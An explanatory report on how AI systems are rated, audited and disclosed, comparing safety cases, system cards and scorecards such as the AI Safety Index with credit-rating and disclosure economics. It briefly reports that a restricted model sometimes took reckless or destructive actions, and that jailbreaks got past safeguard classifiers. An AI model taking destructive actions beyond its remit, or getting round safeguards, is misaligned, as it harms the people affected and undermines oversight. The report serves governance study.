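# Risk ratings, safety cases and disclosure rules for AI systems, and what other industries' schemes show

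## What is rated or disclosed, by whom and for whom

Risk ratings, safety cases and disclosure rules inform people about dangers they cannot examine themselves. Lenders use credit ratings because they cannot check every borrower's books. Safety regulators read the safety arguments that oil platform operators submit, and in many countries people who live near a factory can look up what it emits. Over the past few years, governments, researchers and companies have built similar schemes for artificial intelligence, mostly for the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies that train these models are called developers, and those that train the most capable ones are called frontier developers.

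Users, business customers, investors, insurers and officials all depend on these models, but almost none of them can see how a developer built a model or what its staff found in testing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public information rarely shows the conditions under which a test took place, or whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result.

### Four instruments and one release

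Four instruments are meant to narrow that gap.

| Instrument | What comes out | Who makes it | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Facts about a model, a test or an incident | The developer, by choice or by law | People able to interpret the facts, such as researchers and regulators |
| Rating | A grade, score, rank or class | Usually an outside organisation, a testing laboratory or a public authority | People who want a verdict without studying the evidence |
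| Safety case | An argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use | The developer | Whoever must approve the release |
| Audit | An opinion on whether the developer's claims hold and its practices meet a standard | A qualified outsider with access to non-public information | People who doubt the developer's word, such as insurers |

In June 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released two products based on a new model that was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards. Separate AI systems, which Anthropic calls classifiers, detect requests about subjects such as hacking and biology and route them to a less capable model. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

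The main disclosure was the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, limits and safeguards. Anthropic reported in the card that Mythos 5 behaved about as well as the company's previous public model and slightly worse than Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model. It also reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. Readers have to decide for themselves how much these findings should worry them.

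With a rating, the reader doesn't have to make that decision. One of Anthropic's external partners tested several models with harmful requests about cyberattacks and found Fable 5's safeguards the most robust. Fable 5 complied with none of the requests made in a single message, even when the testers added any of 30 publicly known jailbreaks (tricks for getting round safeguards). A top rank is easy to use, but readers can easily infer too much from this one, because a patient attacker sends many messages. The public knows of this result only because Anthropic chose to publish it.

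A safety case for Fable 5 would start from a claim, such as that public access to the model does not appreciably raise the chance of a serious cyberattack, and break it into smaller claims that somebody can check. Anthropic's announcement contains material for one. The company conceded that it probably cannot rule out every universal jailbreak, a trick that works across many kinds of request. It aimed to make any that remain so slow and costly that its staff can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. As evidence, it reported that outsiders working for a bounty had spent more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak. It added that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had made progress towards one in a short trial.

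An argument in this form lets critics challenge a particular step, and within weeks one step looked weak. The US government imposed export controls because of a jailbreak, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It restored access with a new classifier that blocks the jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

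An auditor would want to see the logs, failed tests and unreleased versions of the model behind the announcement. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits, which show how much the auditor verified and how much the auditor took on trust. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits at the lowest level.

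The instruments depend on one another. Raters often work from system cards, so their grades can be only as reliable as what developers honestly disclose, and an auditor may spend much of an audit reviewing the developer's own safety case.

### A model, a system and a company

A rating can apply to a model (the trained network alone), to a system (the model together with the filters, instructions, tools and monitoring through which people reach it), or to the company that runs the system.

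Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two systems built on the same model. In Anthropic's hacking tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress, although nobody in those tests tried to evade the safeguards. Mythos 5, by Anthropic's account, had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model. A reassuring rating for Fable 5 is therefore no evidence about Mythos 5. An alarming benchmark score for the model without safeguards is also weak evidence about what a member of the public can do with Fable 5. A system's risk can also change while the model stays the same, as it did when Anthropic added the new classifier. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the November versions as one model again, with Fable open to all users and Mythos to organisations that apply.

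Judging a company from one of its products is riskier still. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion that comes from treating a part as the whole, and describe several ways to make one. An auditor may examine the best-behaved product and miss an internal tool with much wider permissions. The developer may relax a filter or connect a new tool after the audit, so the finding describes a configuration that no longer exists. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm inside software that lets it chain many actions.

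A company may also protect its public product well but its model files badly. This matters a great deal for a model with strong hacking ability, because a thief who copies the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) gets the model without the classifiers. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have already lost research secrets to theft, and they conclude that the main unit of an audit should be the whole company. Many of them work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems, so they have an interest in broad audits, but the argument about stolen weights doesn't depend on their authority.

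### Hazard, severity, probability and risk

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, take their vocabulary from international safety standards. A hazard is a source of potential harm. Severity is how bad the harm would be, and probability is how likely it is. Risk combines the probability and the severity. (A more general standard, ISO 31000, treats risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which takes in good surprises as well as bad ones. For safety the narrower sense is more useful.)

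With Fable 5 the hazard is the model's ability to break into computers. The severity runs from a defaced website to a hospital without its records. The probability depends largely on things outside the model, such as how many people want to attack, how many of them the classifiers stop, and how fast defenders repair their software. One common way to combine the two quantities is to multiply them for each scenario and add up the results:

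R = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

Here p is the probability of a scenario within a given period and s is the harm if it happens. Suppose an attack costing $1 billion has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening in a year, and an attack costing $1 million has a one-in-two chance. The rare attack adds $1 million to the expected yearly loss and the common one adds $500,000, so a rater who considered only frequent incidents would miss most of the risk.

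Older industries express risk limits as probabilities. Ziosi and colleagues report that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

Instead, frontier developers mostly set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. These appear in a developer's safety framework, a published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A capability threshold is a limit on the hazard, and Ziosi and colleagues object that it leaves out the setting, including who the likely attackers are, and so gives a developer little basis for deciding how strong the safeguards should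 be. But a developer can test an ability today, whereas nobody has the equivalent of flight-hour statistics for catastrophes that have not happened.

Mixing up these quantities can make true statements look contradictory. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) described Mythos Preview as apparently the company's best-aligned model so far, meaning its behaviour best matched what its developer intended. The same document put the overall risk from misaligned behaviour at "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic explained how both could be true with a comparison quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. A careful, seasoned mountain guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because the seasoned guide can take them up harder mountains.

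If an older model misbehaves seriously in one task out of 10,000 and does a million tasks a year, it causes 100 incidents. A successor that misbehaves in one task out of 50,000, but does 20 million tasks because people trust it with more, causes 400. Each incident may also be worse, since a more capable model can do more damage. Anthropic's analysis divided the probability of harm into the chance that the model attempts a harmful action and the chance that the attempt succeeds despite monitoring and security. Better alignment lowers the chance of an attempt, but greater skill can raise the chance that it succeeds.

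Inherent risk is the risk before any safeguards, and residual risk is what remains after them. Many frontier developers now report marginal risk, the difference from some baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues found that the baselines vary: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model, or a competitor's model. If the baseline keeps moving, risk can rise steadily without any single release looking alarming. Ten releases in a row, each 10% riskier than the one before, would multiply the risk by about 2.6.

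### From model cards to disclosure laws

Disclosure in AI began with an idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its operating characteristics and test results. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that dataset makers similarly document why they assembled the data, what it contains, how they collected it and what it is fit for.

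Later that year, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea to trained models. A model card would be one or two pages long and give the model's intended uses, its unsuitable uses, and test results for separate groups of people, for instance by age, sex and skin type. Mitchell and colleagues were worried that models made more errors for some groups than for others, and that these faults were coming to light only after release. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. Mitchell and colleagues hoped for a wide readership, from engineers choosing between models to people seeking redress for harm caused by a model. They also accepted that developers would keep some training details private. The system card grew out of this proposal, and many people still use "model card" and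 "system card" interchangeably.

Model cards record what a developer has already found, while safety frameworks, which appeared in 2023, contain promises about what it will do later. A grade for a framework can go out of date within weeks because developers revise them. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023, and METR's *Published company policies* lists revisions up to version 3.4, five of them from 2026.

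In May 2024 the UK government announced that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, had signed a common set of promises at a summit in Seoul. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced by AGORA, commits each company to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies set their own thresholds and could withhold information if its danger or commercial sensitivity was out of proportion to the public benefit of publishing it. The text set no penalty for breaking the promises. The European Union, California and New York then made some of these commitments compulsory, in laws that began to bind developers from 2025.

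### Three questions for any scheme

A score is valid if it measures what it claims to measure. A hacking benchmark may be a valid measure of a hazard but a poor measure of risk. A grade for the quality of a company's written policies may be valid, but not if a reader takes it as a grade for safety. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors easily drift towards whatever is most legible, which need not be what matters most for risk.

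A rating is reliable if another rater, or the same test on another day, would give the same score. Reliability does not guarantee validity. Two graders who count the pages of each safety framework will agree perfectly but learn almost nothing about safety. Low reliability does limit validity, however. If two equally good raters' grades correlate at 0.5 and their errors are independent, standard measurement theory implies that neither rater's grades can correlate at more than √0.5, or about 0.71, with what they are trying to measure.

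Another question is whether the scheme changes what developers do. Even a valid and reliable score prevents no harm if nobody acts on it. Developers who do act on it may raise the score without lowering the danger, if that is cheaper. Ziosi and colleagues describe the same incentive in legal risk classes, where companies may game the definitions to land in a less strictly regulated category.

Measuring a scheme's effect requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. Suppose a new scorecard covers a group of developers, and their serious incidents fall from 20 to 12 over the following year. If incidents at similar developers outside the scorecard fell from 20 to 14 in the same year, then other causes, such as better tools or public concern, probably account for six of the eight fewer incidents, and the scorecard for two. Nobody can observe the same company both with and without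 the scheme, so the estimate depends on the comparison group. It is reliable only if incidents in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the scheme. Developers who volunteer for scrutiny may well be the ones who were already careful, so researchers prefer to assign developers to a scheme at random when they can.

There is little evidence of this kind for AI so far. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of some 32,000 model cards, found that the cards had a moderate effect on how often people download a model. But downloads are users' choices, and a developer who wants more of them could build safer models or just write fuller cards. Frontier developers are harder to study, because there are few of them and the same scorecards and laws reach most of them at about the same time. By contrast, there are thousands of factories and restaurants, and inspectors can visit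 some and not others.

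## What economic theory predicts about disclosure and paid ratings

There is little direct evidence about AI, so the first expectations have to come from theory. The best-known result in the economics of disclosure is that companies that know how good their products are will publish the truth even if no law requires it, because buyers take silence as a bad sign.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated this with a seller of apples. The box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller may be vague about the number but may not lie. A buyer who reads "at least six" on the label concludes there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written seven and charged more. A buyer who finds no label concludes the box is empty. So the seller may as well print the true number, even with no competitor. Milgrom (1981), in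 *Good News and Bad News*, proved much the same for a salesman who can report or conceal each piece of data about a product but cannot falsify any. Economists call this process unravelling.

### Five firms

Suppose five firms sell products worth 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Buyers know these values but not which firm sells which product. They pay full value to a firm that proves its quality, and they pay each silent firm the average value of all the silent firms' products. At each stage, the silent firm with the most valuable product decides whether to publish proof of its quality.

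| Firms still silent | Price of a silent firm's product | Best silent firm's gain if publishing is free | Its gain if publishing costs 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 30 | 50 − 30 = 20 | 38 − 30 = 8 |
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | 25 | 40 − 25 = 15 | 28 − 25 = 3 |
| 10, 20, 30 | 20 | 30 − 20 = 10 | 18 − 20 = −2 |
| 10, 20 | 15 | 20 − 15 = 5 | not reached |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | not reached |

When publishing is free, the firms publish one after another until only the worst is silent, and by then buyers know what its silence means. With a cost of 12 the process stops early. The firms at 10, 20 and 30 stay silent and sell at 20. The firm at 30 deserves more, but proving it would cost more than it gained. (Expectations matter here too. If buyers already expected that firm to publish, they would pay a silent firm only 15, and it would rather publish and keep 18.)

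A law forcing the remaining three to publish wouldn't obviously be an improvement. The three would spend 36 between them, and buyers would still pay 60 in total for their products. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the field, cites a 1982 result by Boyan Jovanovic that compulsory disclosure is wasteful when cost is the only reason firms stay silent. To be worth its cost, the law would have to help buyers choose products that suit them or push firms to improve.

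### Where the assumptions fail for AI

Grossman's argument applies to claims that somebody can easily check after the sale, such as the weight of a diamond. It does not cover a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, because "best" has no definite meaning. A developer's score on a public benchmark is fairly similar to the diamond's weight, while "our model is safe" is closer to the doctor's claim. Many of the facts that matter most, such as how much an unrestricted model helped testers plan an attack, are definite, but outsiders cannot check them without access to that model. Grossman's remedy for quality that nobody can verify was a warranty. A carmaker can't prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay for breakdowns, and buyers will suspect a seller who offers less than full cover. A warranty would not help much with the worst harms from AI, since the damage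 could exceed anything a developer could pay.

Free and checkable disclosure also remains incomplete if a firm may honestly have nothing to disclose. Economists trace this problem to *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985). Suppose there are ten firms, two at each quality level, and one of each pair never tested its product. Buyers cannot tell an untested firm from one that is hiding a bad result, so the tested firms with products worth 10 and 20 stay silent. The five untested firms' products are worth 30 on average, so a silent firm's product sells for (5 × 30 + 10 + 20) ÷ 7, or about 25.7. The tested firm with the worst product therefore gets more than twice the 10 it would get by disclosing.

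AI developers are in a similar position, because outsiders often don't know which tests a developer ran or on which version of the model. A duty to publish results may make this worse. Dranove and Jin describe models in which sellers who must disclose whatever they find choose to investigate less. A drug company, for example, might cut back its studies of side effects. By this reasoning, a law that requires developers to publish test results that show danger should also require them to run the tests.

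Milgrom's proof also assumes that buyers can detect any withholding. In his model of a buyer who can absorb only a few of the available facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A sensible buyer assumes that each missing result is no better than the worst one reported, but still learns less than full disclosure would have revealed. Most customers faced with a long system card are probably in this position, and many will be less suspicious than Milgrom's buyer. If buyers in the five-firm example valued every silent firm at 30, the firms at 10 and 20 would never publish. Dranove and Jin note that restaurants have usually not disclosed their hygiene reports until regulation required it.

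Even a relatively safe company may prefer that safety not be discussed. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers. All of them, including any whose cigarettes were less harmful, were reluctant to discuss long-term harm because the news would reduce demand for the whole industry.

For AI, the most important assumption is that buyers will pay for the quality being disclosed. Users of a coding assistant have good reason to ask whether it sometimes deletes files. But if a model helps a stranger attack a hospital, the patients suffer, and other customers may still be satisfied with the model. Suppose the numbers from 10 to 50 measured safety for bystanders, and buyers would pay 30 for any of the five products. Even the safest firm would gain nothing by publishing its number. If publishing cost 1, all five firms would stay silent, and nobody could infer anything from the silence, because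 safe and unsafe firms would have the same reason for it.

A disclosure law would make the facts public in this case, but it would not make customers care about them. Someone who bears the harm or is accountable for it must be able to act on them, such as a regulator who can stop a release or a court that can make the developer pay damages. Liability would partly restore the original incentive, because insurers and investors would want to know which developers were dangerous.

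### What a paid rater reveals

Firms that cannot prove their quality to buyers can hire a certifier buyers trust. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) finds that, in a class of markets, a certifier with no competitors earns the most by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, and still captures a large share of the gains.

The five firms show how this can happen. Suppose the certifier gives the same certificate to every firm above 10 and charges 25 for it. Certified products sell for 35, the average of 20, 30, 40 and 50, and buyers assume that an uncertified product is worth 10. Each certified firm keeps 35 − 25 = 10, the same as it would get without the certificate, so all four will buy it if the fee is slightly under 25. The certifier collects about 100, and buyers learn only which firm is the worst. If it published exact grades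 for a flat fee instead, it could earn at most 45, from three firms paying 15 each. The shared certificate earns more because weak firms will pay a lot to have the same label as strong ones, and strong firms will pay to avoid being taken for the worst.

Celik and Strausz (2026), in *Informative Certification*, reach a different conclusion because they let the certifier offer several contracts at different prices and assume that sellers are unsure of their own quality. A seller's choice of contract then shows buyers what the seller believes, and a monopoly certifier fully reveals those beliefs. But it does too little new testing. Sellers who expect good results gain most from an informative test, so if the certifier offers one to doubtful sellers, it must give confident sellers a better deal to keep them from choosing the same contract. In the paper's running example, the certifier does no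 testing at all. If this lack of testing carries over to AI, it is the more worrying result, because developers often don't know how dangerous their own models are.

### Rating shopping

Lizzeri also found that competition among certifiers can lead to full revelation. But competition also allows rating shopping, in which the rated party sees several ratings and publishes only the one it likes. This inflates published ratings even if every rater is honest.

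Suppose two raters make independent errors that follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The higher of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them. The errors average out to zero, so the expected inflation is half the expected gap. The gap has a standard deviation of √2σ, and its expected size is √(2/π) times that:

Expected inflation = ½ × √2σ × √(2/π) = σ/√π ≈ 0.56σ

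Showing only the best of three ratings inflates a company's score by an average of 0.85σ, where σ is the standard error of a single rating, and showing the best of ten inflates it by 1.54σ, according to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. If raters score out of 100 with a standard error of 10 points, a company that deserves 60 can show 65.6 on average after consulting two raters and 68.5 after consulting three. Raters who rely on the same evidence make similar mistakes, so picking the best of their ratings inflates the score less. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the inflation from consulting two raters falls from 0.56σ to about 0.40σ.

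A reader who knew how many raters the company had consulted could subtract the bias, but companies have no reason to disclose the number. The inflation also grows with σ, so it should be worst for products that are hard to assess. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp made this argument about complex securities in 2009, using a model in which the agencies report truthfully and some investors are naive.

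Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, model raters who may lie. The issuer of an investment pays for a rating only if it chooses to publish it. A rater who privately concludes that the investment is bad can still call it good and collect the fee, but loses future business if the investment defaults. Say the rater's private conclusions are right 80% of the time and 25% of bad investments default. A lie then has a 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% chance of being exposed. If the rater would lose $10 million of future profit, lying pays whenever the fee exceeds $2 million. In a boom, when perhaps only 10% of bad investments default, lying pays whenever the fee exceeds $800,000.

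Bolton and colleagues conclude that two raters following the same rating policy can serve the market worse than one. Two opinions contain more information, but a seller can shop for ratings and publish only the good one. Suppose both raters are honest and each is right 80% of the time, with good and bad investments equally common. A bad investment has a 20% chance of a good rating from one rater and a 36% chance of at least one good rating from two. A sophisticated investor who sees a single good rating infers that the other was bad and puts the odds at even, while a trusting investor still believes the published rating is 80% reliable. The result depends on there being enough trusting investors, because shopping would do little damage if there were none.

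Stahl and Strausz (2017) identify a drawback to the obvious remedy of having buyers pay instead of sellers. Buyers can take a missing certificate as a sign that the seller has something to hide only when sellers pay for certification. When buyers pay, the certifier also profits from keeping the market opaque. Bolton and colleagues would still have issuers pay, but before they see the rating, which removes the rater's reward for inflating it. They would also require publication of every rating, which stops open ratings shopping, and add oversight of raters' methods, because a rater who gets paid regardless has less reason to do careful work. Another option is to let raters publish ratings that issuers did not request. In the model in Wang and Xu's *Race to the Top* (2015), competition reduces ratings inflation when raters can do this and increases it when they cannot.

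Reputation, the usual defense of paid raters, encourages accuracy only if customers want it. Dranove and Jin cite American smog inspectors, who can attract drivers by becoming known for easy passes. Many local motor vehicle departments responded by testing the inspectors anonymously.

### When a score becomes a target

Even an honest, unpaid rater faces Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. A measure that tracks something well tends to stop doing so once people have a reason to raise it.

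Part of the decay is statistical. Suppose a score equals true quality, with a variance of 1, plus random error with a variance of 0.25. Its correlation with quality is 1/√1.25, or 0.89. Once the score matters, some firms find ways to raise it without improving quality. If these gains have a variance of 1 across all firms and are unrelated to quality, the correlation falls to 1/√2.25, or 0.67, even though the raters' methods haven't changed.

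Real quality can fall too, because firms have limited time and staff. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991 for workers with several tasks. *Interaction between Information Acquisition, Operating Activities, and Voluntary Disclosure* (2007) summarises their finding that managers put too much into the tasks that most affect observable measures. Suppose a developer has ten safety engineers, five on work that a scorecard counts and five on work that it doesn't, and the safety from each kind of work equals the square root of the number of engineers on it. Total safety is √5 + √5, or 4.47. If the developer moves four engineers to the counted work, the scored part rises from 2.24 to 3, but total safety falls to √9 + √1, or 4. If it instead hires four more engineers for the counted work, total safety rises to √9 + √5, or 5.24. Whether a scorecard improves safety therefore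 depends on whether developers add effort or take it from uncounted work.

Dranove and Jin report that hospital report cards encouraged providers to avoid the sickest patients. An AI developer could similarly train a model on the kinds of questions a benchmark contains.

### Predictions to test

These models rest on simplified markets, but they make predictions that experience can contradict.

- If unravelling worked fully, compulsory disclosure would bring little news, because people would already have assumed the worst of silent firms. A strong reaction to newly published figures would count against it.
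- Developers should volunteer more about faults that bother their customers than about dangers to outsiders. They should also be vaguest where nobody can tell whether they ran a test.
- Ratings should be more generous when the rated party chooses and pays the rater, especially for large clients, complex products and boom years. Changing who pays should make them stricter, which researchers have tried with auditors.
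- After a score starts to affect sales or penalties, it should improve faster than the harm it stands for, and the gap should be widest where the score is cheap to polish.

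## Scorecards that grade AI companies from their documents

Scorecards are ratings of developers that outside groups make mainly from published documents and survey answers. The graders see little beyond what the developers choose to show. This is a bigger problem than rating shopping, which is not much of a danger because the developers don't pay for the scorecards described here and can't suppress a bad grade.

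### From evidence to a letter grade

The broadest scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators, which are topics on which the Institute's staff collect facts, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance and accountability, information sharing, and existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

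The staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026 from system cards, company policies, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it. xAI did not, though it had answered in earlier editions.

Seven volunteer experts, most of them professors, then read the evidence for the domains they know and gave each company one letter grade per domain. Nobody told them how much each indicator should count. The Institute converted the letters to numbers (an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and so on), averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

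Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, just below the 2.7 needed for a B-. The overall score is the average of six domain scores, so an extra 0.24 in any one domain would have earned Anthropic a B-. If four reviewers graded that domain, one of them could have made the difference by giving an A instead of a B. xAI's 0.65 is an F because a D- starts at 0.7, and an extra 0.3 in one domain would have raised its grade to a D-.

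Five of the nine companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) are within 0.05 of a grade boundary, so moving one step in a single domain could change the overall letter for any of them. OpenAI has already dropped a grade this way, when its score fell from 2.31 (C+) in the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to 2.28 (C) in the summer edition. The Institute's scorecard lists the C, but its discussion of the results still gives OpenAI a C+. The scores are a better guide than the letters, but they are still too rough for small differences to mean much.

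Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are clearly well ahead of everyone else. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth with a score of 1.32. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and failed, as did DeepSeek and Mistral. The best grade in any domain was Anthropic's B+ for information sharing. No company got more than a D+ on existential safety, and the reviewers found that even the leaders had no credible plan for controlling the systems they are trying to build.

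### Weighted criteria and yes-or-no questions

SaferAI, another non-profit, grades only safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept in each area, for instance as a number of deaths from biological weapons. A framework gets 0% for a criterion it ignores, 10% for one it only acknowledges, and 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% for one it treats more fully. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" it.

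The criteria form four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Within each group, SaferAI gives more weight to the criteria it thinks matter most, and the four groups count equally. One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance, then two colleagues reviewed all the scores. Anthropic's group scores of 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% gave it an average of 34%, and OpenAI's average was 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

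Anthropic leads SaferAI's ratings because of its governance score. Without the governance group, OpenAI would be ahead by 33% to 29%. Further down the table, a change in a single grade could also alter the ranking. If one criterion makes up a tenth of the governance group, a company that moves from 0% to 50% on it gains 5 points in governance and 1.25 points overall, which would have been enough to put Google DeepMind above Meta.

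The low scores partly reflect the benchmark, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. To show what is already feasible, they combined the best scores that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all of its rivals' best provisions would score 51%, nearly three times the median. The gap is largest in governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median is 20%.

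These scores describe a single point in time. They cover the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, and SaferAI updated its ranking in July 2026. Readers also can't compare them directly with SaferAI's first ratings, which used marks out of 5, as *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* explains, and drew on system cards and research papers as well as frameworks.

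The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is the simplest of these scorecards to calculate. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which people build other products.) A company's score is the number of "yes" answers to 100 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model (such as data, labour and computing power), 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use and effects. A company earns a point for reporting how much water it used in training, however large the amount, so the index measures openness and is not meant to measure safety.

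*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public material, using an AI agent to help search. Two people then scored each of the 1,300 answers separately and agreed on 89.4% of them. The companies could then correct the record or publish more information, which raised the average score by 9.7 points to 40.7. IBM came first with 95, and Midjourney and xAI tied for last with 14.

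The scorers agreed 89.4% of the time, which slightly overstates their reliability because they would sometimes agree by chance. The average score before the companies responded was about 31 out of 100. Two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree 57% of the time (0.31² + 0.69²). The scorers' rate is therefore about three-quarters of the way from chance to perfect agreement, which is good reliability for judgements about company documents.

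### Why the transparency average fell in 2025

The average score on the Transparency Index dropped from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. The companies graded and the questions also changed between those years, so the drop doesn't by itself show that AI companies became far more secretive.

The effect of the changed line-up is fairly easy to isolate, because nine companies received scores in both years.

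| Companies included | Year | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 in the 2024 edition | 2024 | 58 |
| The nine scored in both years | 2024 | about 55 |
| The same nine | 2025 | 49 |
| All 13 in the 2025 edition | 2025 | 41 |

The nine companies that stayed in the index fell by only five or six points. About two-thirds of the headline drop came from changes in which companies were graded. Those that left had scored above average, and the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

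IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16. The other seven companies all lost points. Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, and the rest lost fewer than ten each. The average fall of five or six points was therefore not typical, and without Mistral it would have been only one or two.

The changed questions are harder to allow for, because nobody knows how the score of a company that behaved identically in both years would have changed. Wan and colleagues kept nine of the 100 questions the same, adapted 36 from older ones and wrote 55 new ones. Many became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point with a vague account of what its model could do, such as "text generation", whereas in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had deliberately trained for. Others became easier. The researchers now often asked for a company's five largest data sources instead of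 all of them, and they gave a point to a company that lacked a piece of information but named the supplier that had it.

Scores also depend on who writes the report. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own in 2024 but left it to the researchers in 2025. Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54, and the others averaged 25. Part of this gap exists because uncooperative companies are also more secretive. Wan and colleagues checked six questions about things that are public by nature, such as a log of changes to the model. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points on these questions, and the others averaged 3.5. This gap is proportionally much smaller, so much of the overall gap probably reflects the effort companies put into the index.

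Still, some companies did publish less. In 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data and the energy it used in training, but in 2025 it disclosed neither. OpenAI stopped naming the company whose computers it trained on. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. Mistral lost points because the researchers assessed a freely downloadable model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025. Most of the nine companies probably became less open, but the 17-point drop greatly overstates the average change.

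### Where the rankings disagree

The scorecards cover different companies. Eight of the nine companies in the Safety Index also appear in at least one of the others.

| Company | Safety Index (0 to 4.3) | SaferAI | Transparency Index (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 35 |
| Google DeepMind (Google in the Transparency Index) | 2.01 | 20% | 41 |
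| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 31 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | not graded | 26 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | 14 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | not graded | 32 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | not graded | 18 |

Among the five companies with all three scores, Anthropic always ranks first and xAI last. The order of the other three varies, mostly for reasons that are easy to trace.

SaferAI scores Meta one point above Google DeepMind because it looks only at what each framework commits the company to. Meta's framework describes specific threat scenarios and gives more detail about monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The Safety Index also counts research, testing and system cards, where Google DeepMind is stronger. The one-point difference at SaferAI would disappear if Google DeepMind had matched Meta's 15% for governance instead of scoring 11%.

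Google scores higher than OpenAI overall in the Transparency Index, but lower on the questions closest to safety. OpenAI earned 60% of the available points on risks and 80% on safeguards, compared with Google's 20% and 40%. Google made up the difference in other areas, such as disclosing more about how it acquires its training data.

DeepSeek shows that a company can be open without having strong safety practices. It narrowly beats Meta on transparency because it publishes its model weights and much about how it trained them. But it has no safety framework, and it scored zero on the Transparency Index's questions about monitoring a model after release. IBM, which scored highest on transparency, doesn't appear in either of the other scorecards. It reported to the index that its model cost about $10 million to build, and a company has less to hide about a modest model than about one at the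 frontier.

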